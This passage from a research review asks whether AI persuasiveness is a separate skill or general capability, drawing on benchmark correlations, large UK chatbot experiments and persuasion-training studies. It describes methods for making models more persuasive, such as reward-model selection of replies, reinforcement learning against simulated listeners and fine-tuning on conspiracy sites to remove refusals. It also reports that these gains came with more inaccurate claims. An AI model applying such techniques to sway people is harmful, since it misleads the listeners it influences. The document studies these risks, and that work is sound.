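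Tadepalli's own reasoning also supports the general-competence view. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a test of whether AI progress on tasks that are easy to check will carry over to tasks that are hard to check, such as AI research. Persuasion can serve as that test only if it draws on abilities that other tasks also need. If models influence people less outside studies because they handle long, untidy tasks badly in general, then they lack general competence, and persuasion may need no special skill.

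### What a distinct skill would predict

If persuasion is a distinct skill, the general-competence view's main predictions should fail. Equally capable models should show large, repeatable gaps in persuasion, training should bring gains that no prompt can match, and researchers should be able to remove the skill without harming explanation. The distinct-skill view also makes some predictions of its own:

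- Among models of equal general capability, those with more practice on real listeners should persuade better.
- Gains from training on people's reactions should do little for a model's teaching or explaining.
- A model's rank in debates should be a poor guide to its rank at winning trust over several weeks or getting strangers to reply. This would show that the wider family contains separate skills, but not that argument itself is one of them.
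- Influence outside studies should stay low as general capability rises, then jump once a company trains a model on real responses, such as sales. To rule out greater access as the cause, the company would have to give the old and new models the same customers and the same number of messages.

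## Whether persuasion scores measure anything beyond general capability

If persuasion is general competence aimed at a goal, a model's exam scores should roughly predict how well it persuades. If persuasion is a separate skill, those predictions should often be wrong, and they should be wrong about the same models across different persuasion tests. To check this, Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models and compared the results with a separate measure of general capability.

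### Nine tests and a common listener

The nine tests came from earlier studies that had each used different models, so nobody could compare their scores directly. The researchers chose tests whose code was public and still ran. They left out tournaments because a model's score depends on its opponents. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-3B, which a good laptop can run, to Claude-Fable-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol.

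In seven of the tests, a language model plays the listener. Three of the original studies had each model play its own listener, so a model that is easily persuaded will look persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave every model the same listener, GPT-4.1-mini, and used GPT-4o as the judge in tests that needed one.

A noisy test will disagree with other tests whatever it measures. To test for noise, the researchers repeatedly split each test's items into random halves and checked whether both halves ranked the models alike. Eight tests passed. The ninth, Mislead Debate, has a model defend a wrong answer in front of two other agents. It failed, apparently largely because a cap on message length cut the arguments short, so the researchers excluded it from the main results.

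### Measuring capability and comparing rankings

To measure general capability, each model was given 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, and 541 prompts from IFEval, a test of following instructions. A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on the other, so each model's score is the average of how many standard deviations it was above or below the fifteen-model mean on each test. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest at +1.15, followed by Claude-Fable-5.1 at +1.08, and Mistral-7B scored lowest at −2.17.

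They then compared rankings by rank correlation. Five invented models show how capability can make two persuasion tests seem to agree (1 is the best place):

| Model | General capability | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the five models rank one place higher or lower on test X than on capability, so the squared differences add up to 4 and rho is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Test Y also correlates with capability at 0.8. The squared differences between X and Y add up to 6, so the correlation between the two tests is 0.7.

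An agreement of 0.7 looks like good evidence that both tests measure persuasion. But if X and Y had nothing in common except that each follows capability at 0.8, we would still expect them to agree at about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A partial correlation takes this expected part out:

(ρ<sub>XY</sub> − ρ<sub>XC</sub>ρ<sub>YC</sub>) / √((1 − ρ<sub>XC</sub>²)(1 − ρ<sub>YC</sub>²)),

where C stands for capability. Here it gives (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17. Roughly speaking, that is how well X and Y would agree among models of equal capability.

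### What the tests showed

Model rankings agreed only weakly across the eight reliable tests. The mean rank correlation over the 28 pairs of tests was 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. Noise within the tests explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raises the mean only to 0.29. Seven models came first on at least one of the full set of nine tests, and Claude-Fable-5.1 came first on two and last on another.

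How closely each test followed general capability varied enormously:

| Test | What the model has to do | Kind | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win a listener over to a social or political claim | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify one of two arguments, judged against GPT-4's attempt | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
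| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get a listener to say a secret codeword without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and extract money | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Manipulation | −0.57 |

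With fifteen models, a random ordering will produce a correlation further from zero than 0.52 about one time in twenty, so the correlations for Benign Request and False Claim are near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. The 0.90 correlation for Subjective Opinion is well beyond that limit. The models' ranking on that test was closer to their ranking by capability score than to their ranking on any other persuasion test.

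The five rational-persuasion tests agreed with one another at 0.56 on average. The three manipulation tests showed almost no agreement with one another (0.03) or with the other tests (0.06). Another research group has found similarly unstable rankings across manipulation tasks. Claude-Fable-5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulation tests.

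Capability explains much of the agreement among the rational tests. Multiplying each pair's correlations with capability, as in the toy example, gives an expected agreement of about 0.42 if the tests shared nothing else. The observed figure was 0.56, so perhaps three-quarters of it can be explained without persuasive skill. This is a rough calculation from the published figures, and Dementaviciute and colleagues did not make it.

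The split between rational persuasion and manipulation is uncertain. The researchers tried eighteen ways of sorting the tests into groups, and after correcting for this, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 39% of the time. Some of the sorting was also debatable. They counted Benign Request as rational because its goal is harmless, even though its prompt offers the model fifteen manipulative strategies.

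### The False Claim test

The strangest result in the table is that the better a model was at everything else, the worse it did on False Claim. The test gives each model 120 questions, each with a false answer, and asks it to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer in each of eleven styles, such as an appeal to authority. To invent an example, a model might be asked to convince a listener that Chopin was born in Vienna. The listener reads the paragraph and answers the question, and the model scores whenever the listener gives the false answer.

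Many capable models declined to argue for falsehoods, often without refusing outright. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused directly, so the 64% of its paragraphs that corrected the falsehood were counted as ordinary attempts in the main scores. Counting both direct and indirect refusals, the share of paragraphs declined ranged from 12% for EXAONE-4.0.1-32B to 84% for Claude-Fable-5.1. More capable models declined more often (a correlation of 0.76), and models that declined more often scored lower (−0.81).

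GPT-5.6-Sol's rank depends heavily on whether the score includes paragraphs in which it didn't argue for the false answer. It argued for the false answer in roughly 475 of 1,320 paragraphs and succeeded in 91% of those, or about 430. If its corrections in the other paragraphs fooled nobody, its overall score would be about 33%. A hypothetical weaker model that argued as often as EXAONE, in 88% of paragraphs, and succeeded at the median rate across models, 63%, would score about 55% and rank well above it. If only genuine attempts count, GPT-5.6-Sol would lead, 91% to 63%.

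The same thing happened across the real models. When Dementaviciute and colleagues rescored the test using only genuine attempts, the models that had declined most often tended to be the best persuaders, and the ranking followed capability. The test's average correlation with the other seven rose from −0.26 to 0.38. So the negative correlation in the table mostly reflects how willing models were to argue for falsehoods, and is not evidence that capable models are bad at it.

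The rescored figures have weaknesses too. Claude-Fable-5.1's success rate comes from only about 210 paragraphs, which may have been unusually easy. The listener's task also resembles a reading-comprehension exercise, since a small model reads a passage and then answers a question about its subject. GPT-5.6-Sol's 91% success rate may therefore show mainly that it stated the false answer clearly and confidently. Writing such a passage takes ordinary competence, which fits the general-competence view, but the result may be weak evidence of how well a model can deceive a person who has reason to doubt.

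The researchers could not correct the other manipulation tests in this way because refusals left almost nothing to rescore. Claude-Fable-5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B refused nearly every round of MakeMePay, probably because of their safety training. Leaving out direct refusals raised the mean agreement between the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.34. More than half of that rise came from one model's refusal to play one game, which could affect the average this much because there were so few models.

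### Taking capability out of the rankings

Dementaviciute and colleagues then calculated the partial correlation between every pair of tests, controlling for general capability. For Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat, the correlation fell from 0.56 to −0.01. Capability accounts for all of the original correlation, because the two tests' correlations with capability, 0.90 and 0.63, multiply to 0.57.

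Controlling for capability can also raise the correlation between two persuasion scores. Scores on False Claim and Reduce Meat have a correlation of −0.11. One score falls with capability (a correlation of −0.57) and the other rises with it (0.63), so from capability alone we would expect a correlation of about −0.57 × 0.63 = −0.36. The observed correlation is higher than that, and the partial correlation, which controls for capability, is 0.39.

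The mean agreement over all 28 pairs fell from 0.25 to 0.15. To check whether the calculation itself caused the fall, the researchers reran it 2,000 times with the models in random order instead of capability order. A fall this large was rare.

Someone who thinks persuasion is a separate skill can point out that 0.15 is above zero, so the tests share something that exam questions don't measure. They can add that the calculation may have removed too much. If the companies that build the most capable models also train them most in persuasion, the skill rises with capability, and removing the effect of capability removes part of the skill. Refusals could also hide some of it, since two equally skilled models will score differently if one of them declines the task.

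On the general-competence view, the 0.15 could reflect general competence that the two benchmarks didn't measure. Neither MMLU-Pro nor IFEval tests whether a model can write a good paragraph, and nearly every persuasion test does. The tests also share a listener and a judge, so a model that happens to suit GPT-4.1-mini would score higher on several tests at once. It is also unclear whether 0.15 differs from zero. Even before the researchers controlled for capability, the uncertainty from having only fifteen models ranged from 0.00 to 0.50.

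The 0.15 therefore doesn't favour either side much. It does weaken one version of the distinct-skill view, in which a single large persuasive skill, independent of capability, affects results on all these tests. Such a skill should have left more agreement between the tests, unless refusals hid much of it. Several narrow skills, each useful on one or two tests, would fit the figures as well as no special skill at all.

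### Larger models

Before this comparison, researchers had mostly approached the question by asking whether bigger models persuade better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 models write messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, and measured the views of 25,982 people, most of whom had read one of the messages. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers gave the 22 open models identical post-training so that they could isolate the effect of size.

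Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly. Each tenfold increase in size was associated with about 2.9 percentage points more attitude change. Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model many times smaller.

The researchers then looked for what the larger models were doing better. A simple score from 0 to 3 for whether a message was in legible English, kept to the topic and argued for its assigned side predicted persuasiveness. Length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the link between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

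Writing coherent English on the assigned topic is a basic part of general competence, so the finding supports the idea that persuasion tests partly measure competence. But it explains differences among weaker models much better than differences among stronger ones. The two frontier models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, so these scores can't explain why one good model is more persuasive than another. Hackenburg and colleagues also warned that they had observed these scores rather than assigned them at random, so the scores may stand in for something they did not measure.

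The researchers assume the general-competence view in one remark. They doubted that developers had trained GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus to be less persuasive. They reasoned that persuasion is so close to creative writing and argument that such training could easily make a model worse in general. They offered this as a reason to trust their results but did not test it.

A good model has more room to show its strength in a live conversation than in a short message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, most of whom chatted with a model that was trying to change their view on a political issue. A tenfold increase in the computing power used in training, the study's measure of scale, raised persuasion by 1.6 points overall and by 1.8 points among models with identical post-training.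 Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.3 points, with a margin of error from about −1.2 to 1.9.

At the top of the range, scale stopped being a reliable guide to persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be equal in scale, moved people by 8.6 and 11.8 points, and the newer one also beat the much larger GPT-4.5. That gap could reflect a separate skill, but scale is not the same as capability, and OpenAI may have improved the newer version in many other ways too.

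### Simulated and human listeners

Five of the eight reliable tests in the fifteen-model comparison depend on GPT-4.1-mini changing its answer or giving way. It is doubtful how closely this resembles a person changing their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. The best, GPT-5.5, matched the real poster 59% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

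The models also made consistent errors. People were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced something new, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. This weakens one of Dementaviciute and colleagues' checks. When they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a Claude model on two tests, the rankings stayed much the same (0.77 and 0.83), but that may be because the two models share preferences that people don't have.

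Two of the eight tests are less exposed to this problem. Rewrite Text uses a scorer trained on human judgements of which text is more persuasive. In Rationale, the AI judge matched 77% of the available human verdicts. Scores on both tests correlate fairly closely with general capability (0.58 and 0.65), so the link doesn't seem to come only from using simulated listeners. However, people can rate a text as persuasive without being persuaded by it.

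*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. With few exceptions, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The first experiment ranked four models on immigration and on the minimum wage, and the two orderings had a rank correlation of 0.8. Grok 4 was not a weak model in general, since it scored about twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard knowledge test, as OpenAI's o3 had three months earlier.

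This looks like the kind of repeatable gap that the distinct-skill view predicts. But both issues were tested in political conversations, so a steady ranking across them doesn't show how the models would rank at fundraising or fraud. The order also depended on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to rely on information, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points, while the other three models improved slightly. The published averages give a rank correlation of only 0.4 between the order under those instructions and the order under a plain request to persuade.

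The contest with human experts suggests that such rankings may reflect how many checkable factual claims a persuader makes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of these claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Accurate claims alone accounted for 75%, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

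That finding fits poorly with the general-competence view, which holds that a model persuades well partly because it knows the subject. Confident errors earn no marks on a knowledge test, but they apparently helped persuade these listeners. Still, producing many relevant claims quickly is a general ability, and a model that does it less may just tend to say less. Some differences between frontier models may therefore be differences in propensity rather than capability.

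Tests on people can also disagree, so weak agreement between persuasion tests is not just an artefact of using AI listeners. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two large experiments on whether chatbots can change people's opinions and get them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The chatbots had sizeable effects on people's actions, but there was no evidence that these effects were correlated with their effects on opinions. Giving information changed opinions but did not detectably change actions.

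### What correlations across models can show

Even if a better comparison found that persuasion and general capability correlate almost perfectly, they could still be separate skills. Among children aged five to fifteen, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both grow with age, but among ten-year-olds the link nearly disappears.

Newer and larger language models tend to be better at most things, so scores for almost any two abilities will correlate across a wide range of models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly to knowledge benchmarks as to other reasoning benchmarks. This could mean that the benchmarks fail to distinguish reasoning from knowledge, that reasoning and knowledge are one ability, or that they are two abilities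 that happen to improve together. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, and they can't show whether persuasion is separate from general capability either.

Desai and colleagues also found that the way a benchmark scores its answers can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. Benchmarks that use an AI judge to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were meant to measure. Dementaviciute and colleagues looked for such effects among their persuasion tests and found no clear pattern, but eight tests are too few to rule them out.

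The comparison with ten-year-olds also helps explain a result in the fifteen-model study. Average agreement among the eight tests was 0.35 for the ten weaker models but 0.00 for the five frontier models. Regulators worry most about these five, and which of them looks most dangerous may depend largely on the choice of test.

On the distinct-skill view, this result is what we should expect once models are close enough in general capability that it no longer hides other differences. But the five models had capability scores between +0.32 and +1.15, while the full set went down to −2.17. In so narrow a range, small errors could reorder the rankings even if every test measured only general capability. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Claude-Fable-5.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol declined much of the manipulative work. And with only five models, replacing one could change the average considerably.

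A larger set of frontier models, human listeners, and tests that separate refusals from failures would all help. But persuasion and general capability could still rise together across models even if they are separate, as height and vocabulary do in growing children. Researchers can test whether they are separate by training a model to persuade and checking what else changes.

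## What training a model to persuade changes

A model that scores higher after persuasion training may have learned something new, or it may now do more consistently what it already did on its better attempts. The score alone is not enough to tell which, but the details of the training and a comparison with prompting provide some clues.

### The British experiments

The largest test of persuasion training is part of three British chatbot experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants, but only 42,357 separate people, since some joined more than one. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public.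 The researchers told each model which side to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the average gap between the two groups' final ratings, which is the persuasive effect, was 9.4 points.

The relative gains sound large: up to 51% from post-training and up to 27% from prompting. The gains in points look more modest.

| What the researchers changed | Effect without the change | Gain in points | Relative gain |
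|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model chose the replies of open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| A reward model chose the replies of companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Open models copied successful conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (may be chance) | 4% |
| The prompt told the model to rely on information | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| The model had personal details about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Ten times more computing power (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |

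The 27% figure is published, and the other percentages are calculated from the published effects in points. The 51% figure probably describes Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 when a reward model chose its replies.

The information prompt told the model to lead with facts the person was unlikely to know and to cite studies. Prompts that required more attention to the listener, by drawing out the person's views before arguing or by appealing to their moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Personal details such as age, party and reasons for holding a view never added more than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these approaches may work better for humans than for AI, for instance if people find AI less empathetic.

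### How the training worked

The researchers tried two methods of persuasion training. The simpler one was fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a chosen set of examples:

1. They collected about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.
2. They trained Llama models on these conversations, so that the models' replies became more like the successful ones.

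The other method used a reward model:

1. They took 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade somebody, along with each person's ratings before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the person would move.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scored the candidates, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

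The researchers tested fine-tuning and a reward model, separately and together, on a small and a very large Llama model. Fine-tuning added almost nothing, and the combination was no better than the reward model alone.

Copying successful conversations may have failed because it has the same problem as the charity's warm letters. If somebody moved 30 points in a conversation, the change may be due more to the person than to what the model wrote. A model that copies the conversation would then be copying words that happened to reach an easily persuaded person. The reward model could avoid some of this because it also read the person's side of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

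Fine-tuning did seem to help in a smaller experiment. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that others had already altered to refuse less. It still refused instructions to be persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied, and then on arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. The final model's texts changed readers' views by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy-trained version's texts did.

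Finally, they gave the model pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed its reader's view much more than the other, and trained it to prefer the more successful one. This added only 0.03 standard deviations, which is consistent with no effect.

The 0.30 is hard to interpret because the comparison model had just learned to write like a conspiracy blog. Training on ordinary arguments may have repaired some of that damage as well as taught persuasion, and no version had persuasion training without conspiracy training first. GPT-4's texts also did no better than neutral ones, which suggests that this setup made it hard for any text to persuade. The experiment does show that a model can need separate training for willingness and skill, since the conspiracy stage was included only to stop refusals.

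### Choosing among replies a model could already write

The reward model in the British experiments chose among replies without changing the models that wrote them. Llama wrote every reply participants saw in its conversations, so someone who holds the general-competence view can say that Llama could already persuade and the reward model only filtered out its weaker attempts.

The pattern of gains fits this. If the candidates' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the usual formula for the gain from picking one of *k* replies is

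gain per turn ≈ r × E<sub>k</sub> × σ,

where σ is how much the candidates vary, r is how well the reward model's scores track their real persuasiveness, and E<sub>k</sub> is how far the best of *k* typically lies above the average, about 1.6 standard deviations for 12 replies and 1.9 for 20. If the candidates vary half as much, the gain halves. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why the method did little for companies' own models, whose replies are more consistent. Those models had less room to improve because they rarely wrote a poor reply.

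Some of the gain may have come simply from filtering out poor replies. Among weak models, coherence and staying on topic explain much of the difference in persuasiveness, and any sensible reward model would reject a muddled reply. The researchers did not compare their reward model with one trained to pick good replies in general. If a general reward model had added 2 points to Llama's effect, very little of the 2.3-point gain would have come from knowledge about persuasion.

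Defenders of the distinct-skill view have a good answer, because the reward model had itself learned what persuades from the measured reactions of real people. That is roughly the practice the LessWrong contributor thought models lacked. Persuasion seemed earlier to require a sense of which of ten good points will move a particular person, and picking one reply out of twelve is very close to that.

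It is also a stretch to say that Llama could already persuade this well. Conversations averaged seven turns. If Llama picked one of its own twelve candidate replies at random each turn, it would match all seven of the reward model's choices in about one in 36 million conversations. Harding and Sharadin required reliable success so that a lucky run would not count as an ability. The figure overstates the problem because the second-best reply is often nearly as good, but a model that writes a good reply one time in twelve still doesn't do so reliably.

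Perhaps the skill belongs to Llama and the reward model together. A system's abilities can differ from those of the model inside it, as when a perfect filter blocks an ability that the model still has. The combination is what matters for judging risk. With the reward model choosing its replies, the small Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

But the reward model was a copy of GPT-4o, and it may have had most of the ability it needed before its extra training. Researchers could check by asking an ordinary GPT-4o to pick the most persuasive of the twelve replies. If it did nearly as well as the reward model, the 56,283 conversations added little to the reward model's ability, and a generally capable model can already judge what will persuade.

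For the strongest models, the results favour the general-competence view. Using a reward model to choose among replies added 0.6 points on average, and nothing in one of the two experiments that used it, whereas a prompt added 2.3 points across all models. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method understates what a reward model could do, because the candidate replies at each turn all came from the same prompt and so were similar.

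### Persuasion and accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. A search-enabled model checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Under the information prompt, the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. When the reward model chose the open models' replies, their accurate share fell by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its accurate share was 12.5 points lower. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness about the same.

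The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When told to make up evidence, the largest Llama made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Anthropic's 2024 study, by contrast, the prompt that allowed invention produced the most persuasive arguments. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

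If persuasion training worked by improving general competence, accuracy should have held steady or risen. The fall in accuracy suggests instead that the training mostly got models to use what they knew more freely and with less care. An exam candidate who knows ten facts about the French Revolution would do much the same if the examiner demanded twenty-five. The candidate would write down the ten and guess the rest, and the longer answer might well impress a reader who couldn't check it, even though the candidate had learned no more history.

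The researchers also estimated that combining the most effective model, prompt, personalisation and post-training produces an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. These conversations contained 22.5 factual claims each, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. So a listener would hear about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, instead of about 5 and 1.

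### Training against simulated listeners

Unlike choosing among replies, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. It scores the model's attempts and makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used it to train Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, to persuade.

The framework comes from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. Suppose 30 of a trader's 100 second-hand phones are good, and customers buy only if a phone is at least 50% likely to be good. If the trader says nothing, nobody buys. If the trader identifies every good phone, 30 sell. The trader can sell more by disclosing only part of what they know, under an announced policy of recommending all 30 good phones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A recommended phone is then 50%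 likely to be good, so all 60 sell, even though the customers know the policy.

In Cheng and You's experiment, the small model argued for a claim to another language model, which rated its agreement from 1 to 7 before and after. The change in rating was the small model's reward. Training used about 2,700 claims, mostly from online debates, and the listener was always Llama-3.1-8B, which was not updated during training. The table shows the average gain in rating over three rounds of argument, before and after training with two standard methods, PPO and GRPO.

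| Listener | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The gain nearly doubled with the familiar listener and carried over to the other two, so the model had learned more than how to persuade one particular listener. Training made almost no difference with the familiar listener when the model had a single message instead of three rounds. Cheng and You report that the trained model gave more information and qualified its claims more carefully.

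This doesn't show much about persuading people, because every listener was a language model. The choice of listener mattered more than the training. The untrained model moved Mistral-7B by 1.34 points, further than DeepSeek-R1, the strongest persuader tested, moved Llama-3.1-8B (1.27). Cheng and You had 45 people check whether the listener's reactions in 149 conversations were reasonable, and concluded that they were. But this check didn't measure whether the people themselves were persuaded, and language models tend to agree with one another about what is convincing more than they agree with people.

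The trained model also scored lower than larger models with no persuasion training. With the same listener, it scored 0.38, compared with 0.44 for a Llama model more than twenty times its size, 0.62 for GPT-4o and 1.27 for DeepSeek-R1. Targeted training therefore made up for most of a large difference in size, which supports the distinct-skill view, but the trained model still scored far below the most capable models, which supports the general-competence view.

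*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that rewards the persuader after each turn as well as at the end of the conversation. The researchers probe a simulated listener to estimate how each turn changed its view, and base the reward on that estimate. This produced better persuaders than rewarding the outcome alone, and the gains carried over to listeners not used in training. A model trained this way might learn to keep track of what a listener thinks, a skill that OpenAI's o3 mostly lacked in the policy game. It is not yet known whether that skill would transfer to people.

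### The contest with human experts

The researchers did not train any of the models in the 2026 contest with human experts to persuade, so the contest shows how far general models get with a good prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Software matched each arriving participant with a persuader, either AI or human, and participants typed messages without knowing which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

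Models given the information prompt from the British experiments moved people's views by about 13 points compared with the control group. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. None of the researchers' 318 estimates of how well individual humans persuaded was higher than the AI average.

The debaters' eight hours of coaching were a small experiment in training people. The coaching tool showed 43 of them how much each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. If persuasion is a distinct skill, feedback about real listeners should improve it, yet this feedback did little for people who already argued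 very well. However, eight hours is a short time, and the debaters still had to type.

Limiting the AI to the coached debaters' speed and message length cut its lead over them from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

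A general model with a suitable prompt raised about three times as much as professional canvassers. This counts against the idea that good persuasion requires long practice on real listeners. However, the canvassers had presumably practised talking to people more than typing to strangers, and the stakes were at most £1. The researchers also tested the speed and length limits only on opinions, so it is unclear whether a slowed-down Claude would still have raised more than the canvassers.

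In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

### Whether supplying information fast is a persuasive skill

If AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, its persuasiveness looks like general competence, because quick recall of facts also helps a model write a briefing or answer a medical question.

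A good teacher, however, doesn't fit as many facts as possible into a lesson. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and a pupil who heard that many in a quarter of an hour would probably remember few of them. So the models may have fast recall, which is a general ability, and a habit of using it in a way that suits persuasion better than teaching. This kind of habit is a propensity that a prompt can turn on.

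Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people, and the reasons have different implications:

- **Each claim adds a little evidence.** Persuasion then depends on knowing the subject, as the general-competence view holds.
- **More claims make it likelier that one of them suits the listener.** Quantity then replaces the skill of reading people. A model that can't tell which of ten points will work can make all ten.
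- **A long list makes a case look strong.** Quantity then works as a cue, whatever the claims say. This is closer to the knack that Socrates described, which works on people who don't know the subject.

The data can't distinguish between these three explanations. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, but that fits all three, since most listeners can't check what they hear.

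The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. In the British experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation with the reward model, which would predict a gain of about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3. This estimate is rough because an extra claim may matter more in a conversation that has few of them. Still, the reward model seems to have improved something besides quantity, perhaps which claims the models made or how they phrased them.

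The results from the slowed-down AI support the same conclusion. It made about 12 claims per conversation. The published percentages imply that the coached debaters made fewer than 5, yet they were just as persuasive. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or they were also persuading in some way that the claim count doesn't measure. In either case, the best human persuaders would have some skill that the models lack, and the models would be making up for it with speed.

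### An experiment that would decide

None of these studies checked whether persuasion training changed a model's other abilities, apart from its accuracy while persuading. A better experiment would start with three copies of one capable model:

1. Train one copy to persuade, using the reactions of real listeners as the reward.
2. Train another copy for just as long on something unrelated, such as writing clear summaries.
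3. Leave the last copy untrained, but spend a similar effort finding the prompt that makes it most persuasive.

The researchers would then compare how well the copies persuade new people on new issues, with equal limits on speed and length. They would also test three other abilities. They could measure explanation by whether readers answer questions correctly after reading what a copy wrote, teaching by whether pupils solve new problems a week later, and reading people by whether a copy can find out what someone knows and values, as in the policy game.

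| Persuasion, compared with the prompted copy | Explaining, teaching and reading people | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No better | Unchanged | Training redirected an existing ability |
| Better | Better too | Training improved general competence |
| Better | Unchanged | Training added a distinct skill |
| Better | Worse | A distinct skill, or a new habit that spoils explanations |

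The prompted copy matters because explaining and teaching would stay the same whether training redirected an existing ability or added a separate one. The copy trained on summaries shows how much extra training of any kind changes these abilities. The tests would also have to be large, because a small test could easily miss a real improvement in teaching and make persuasion look more separate than it is.

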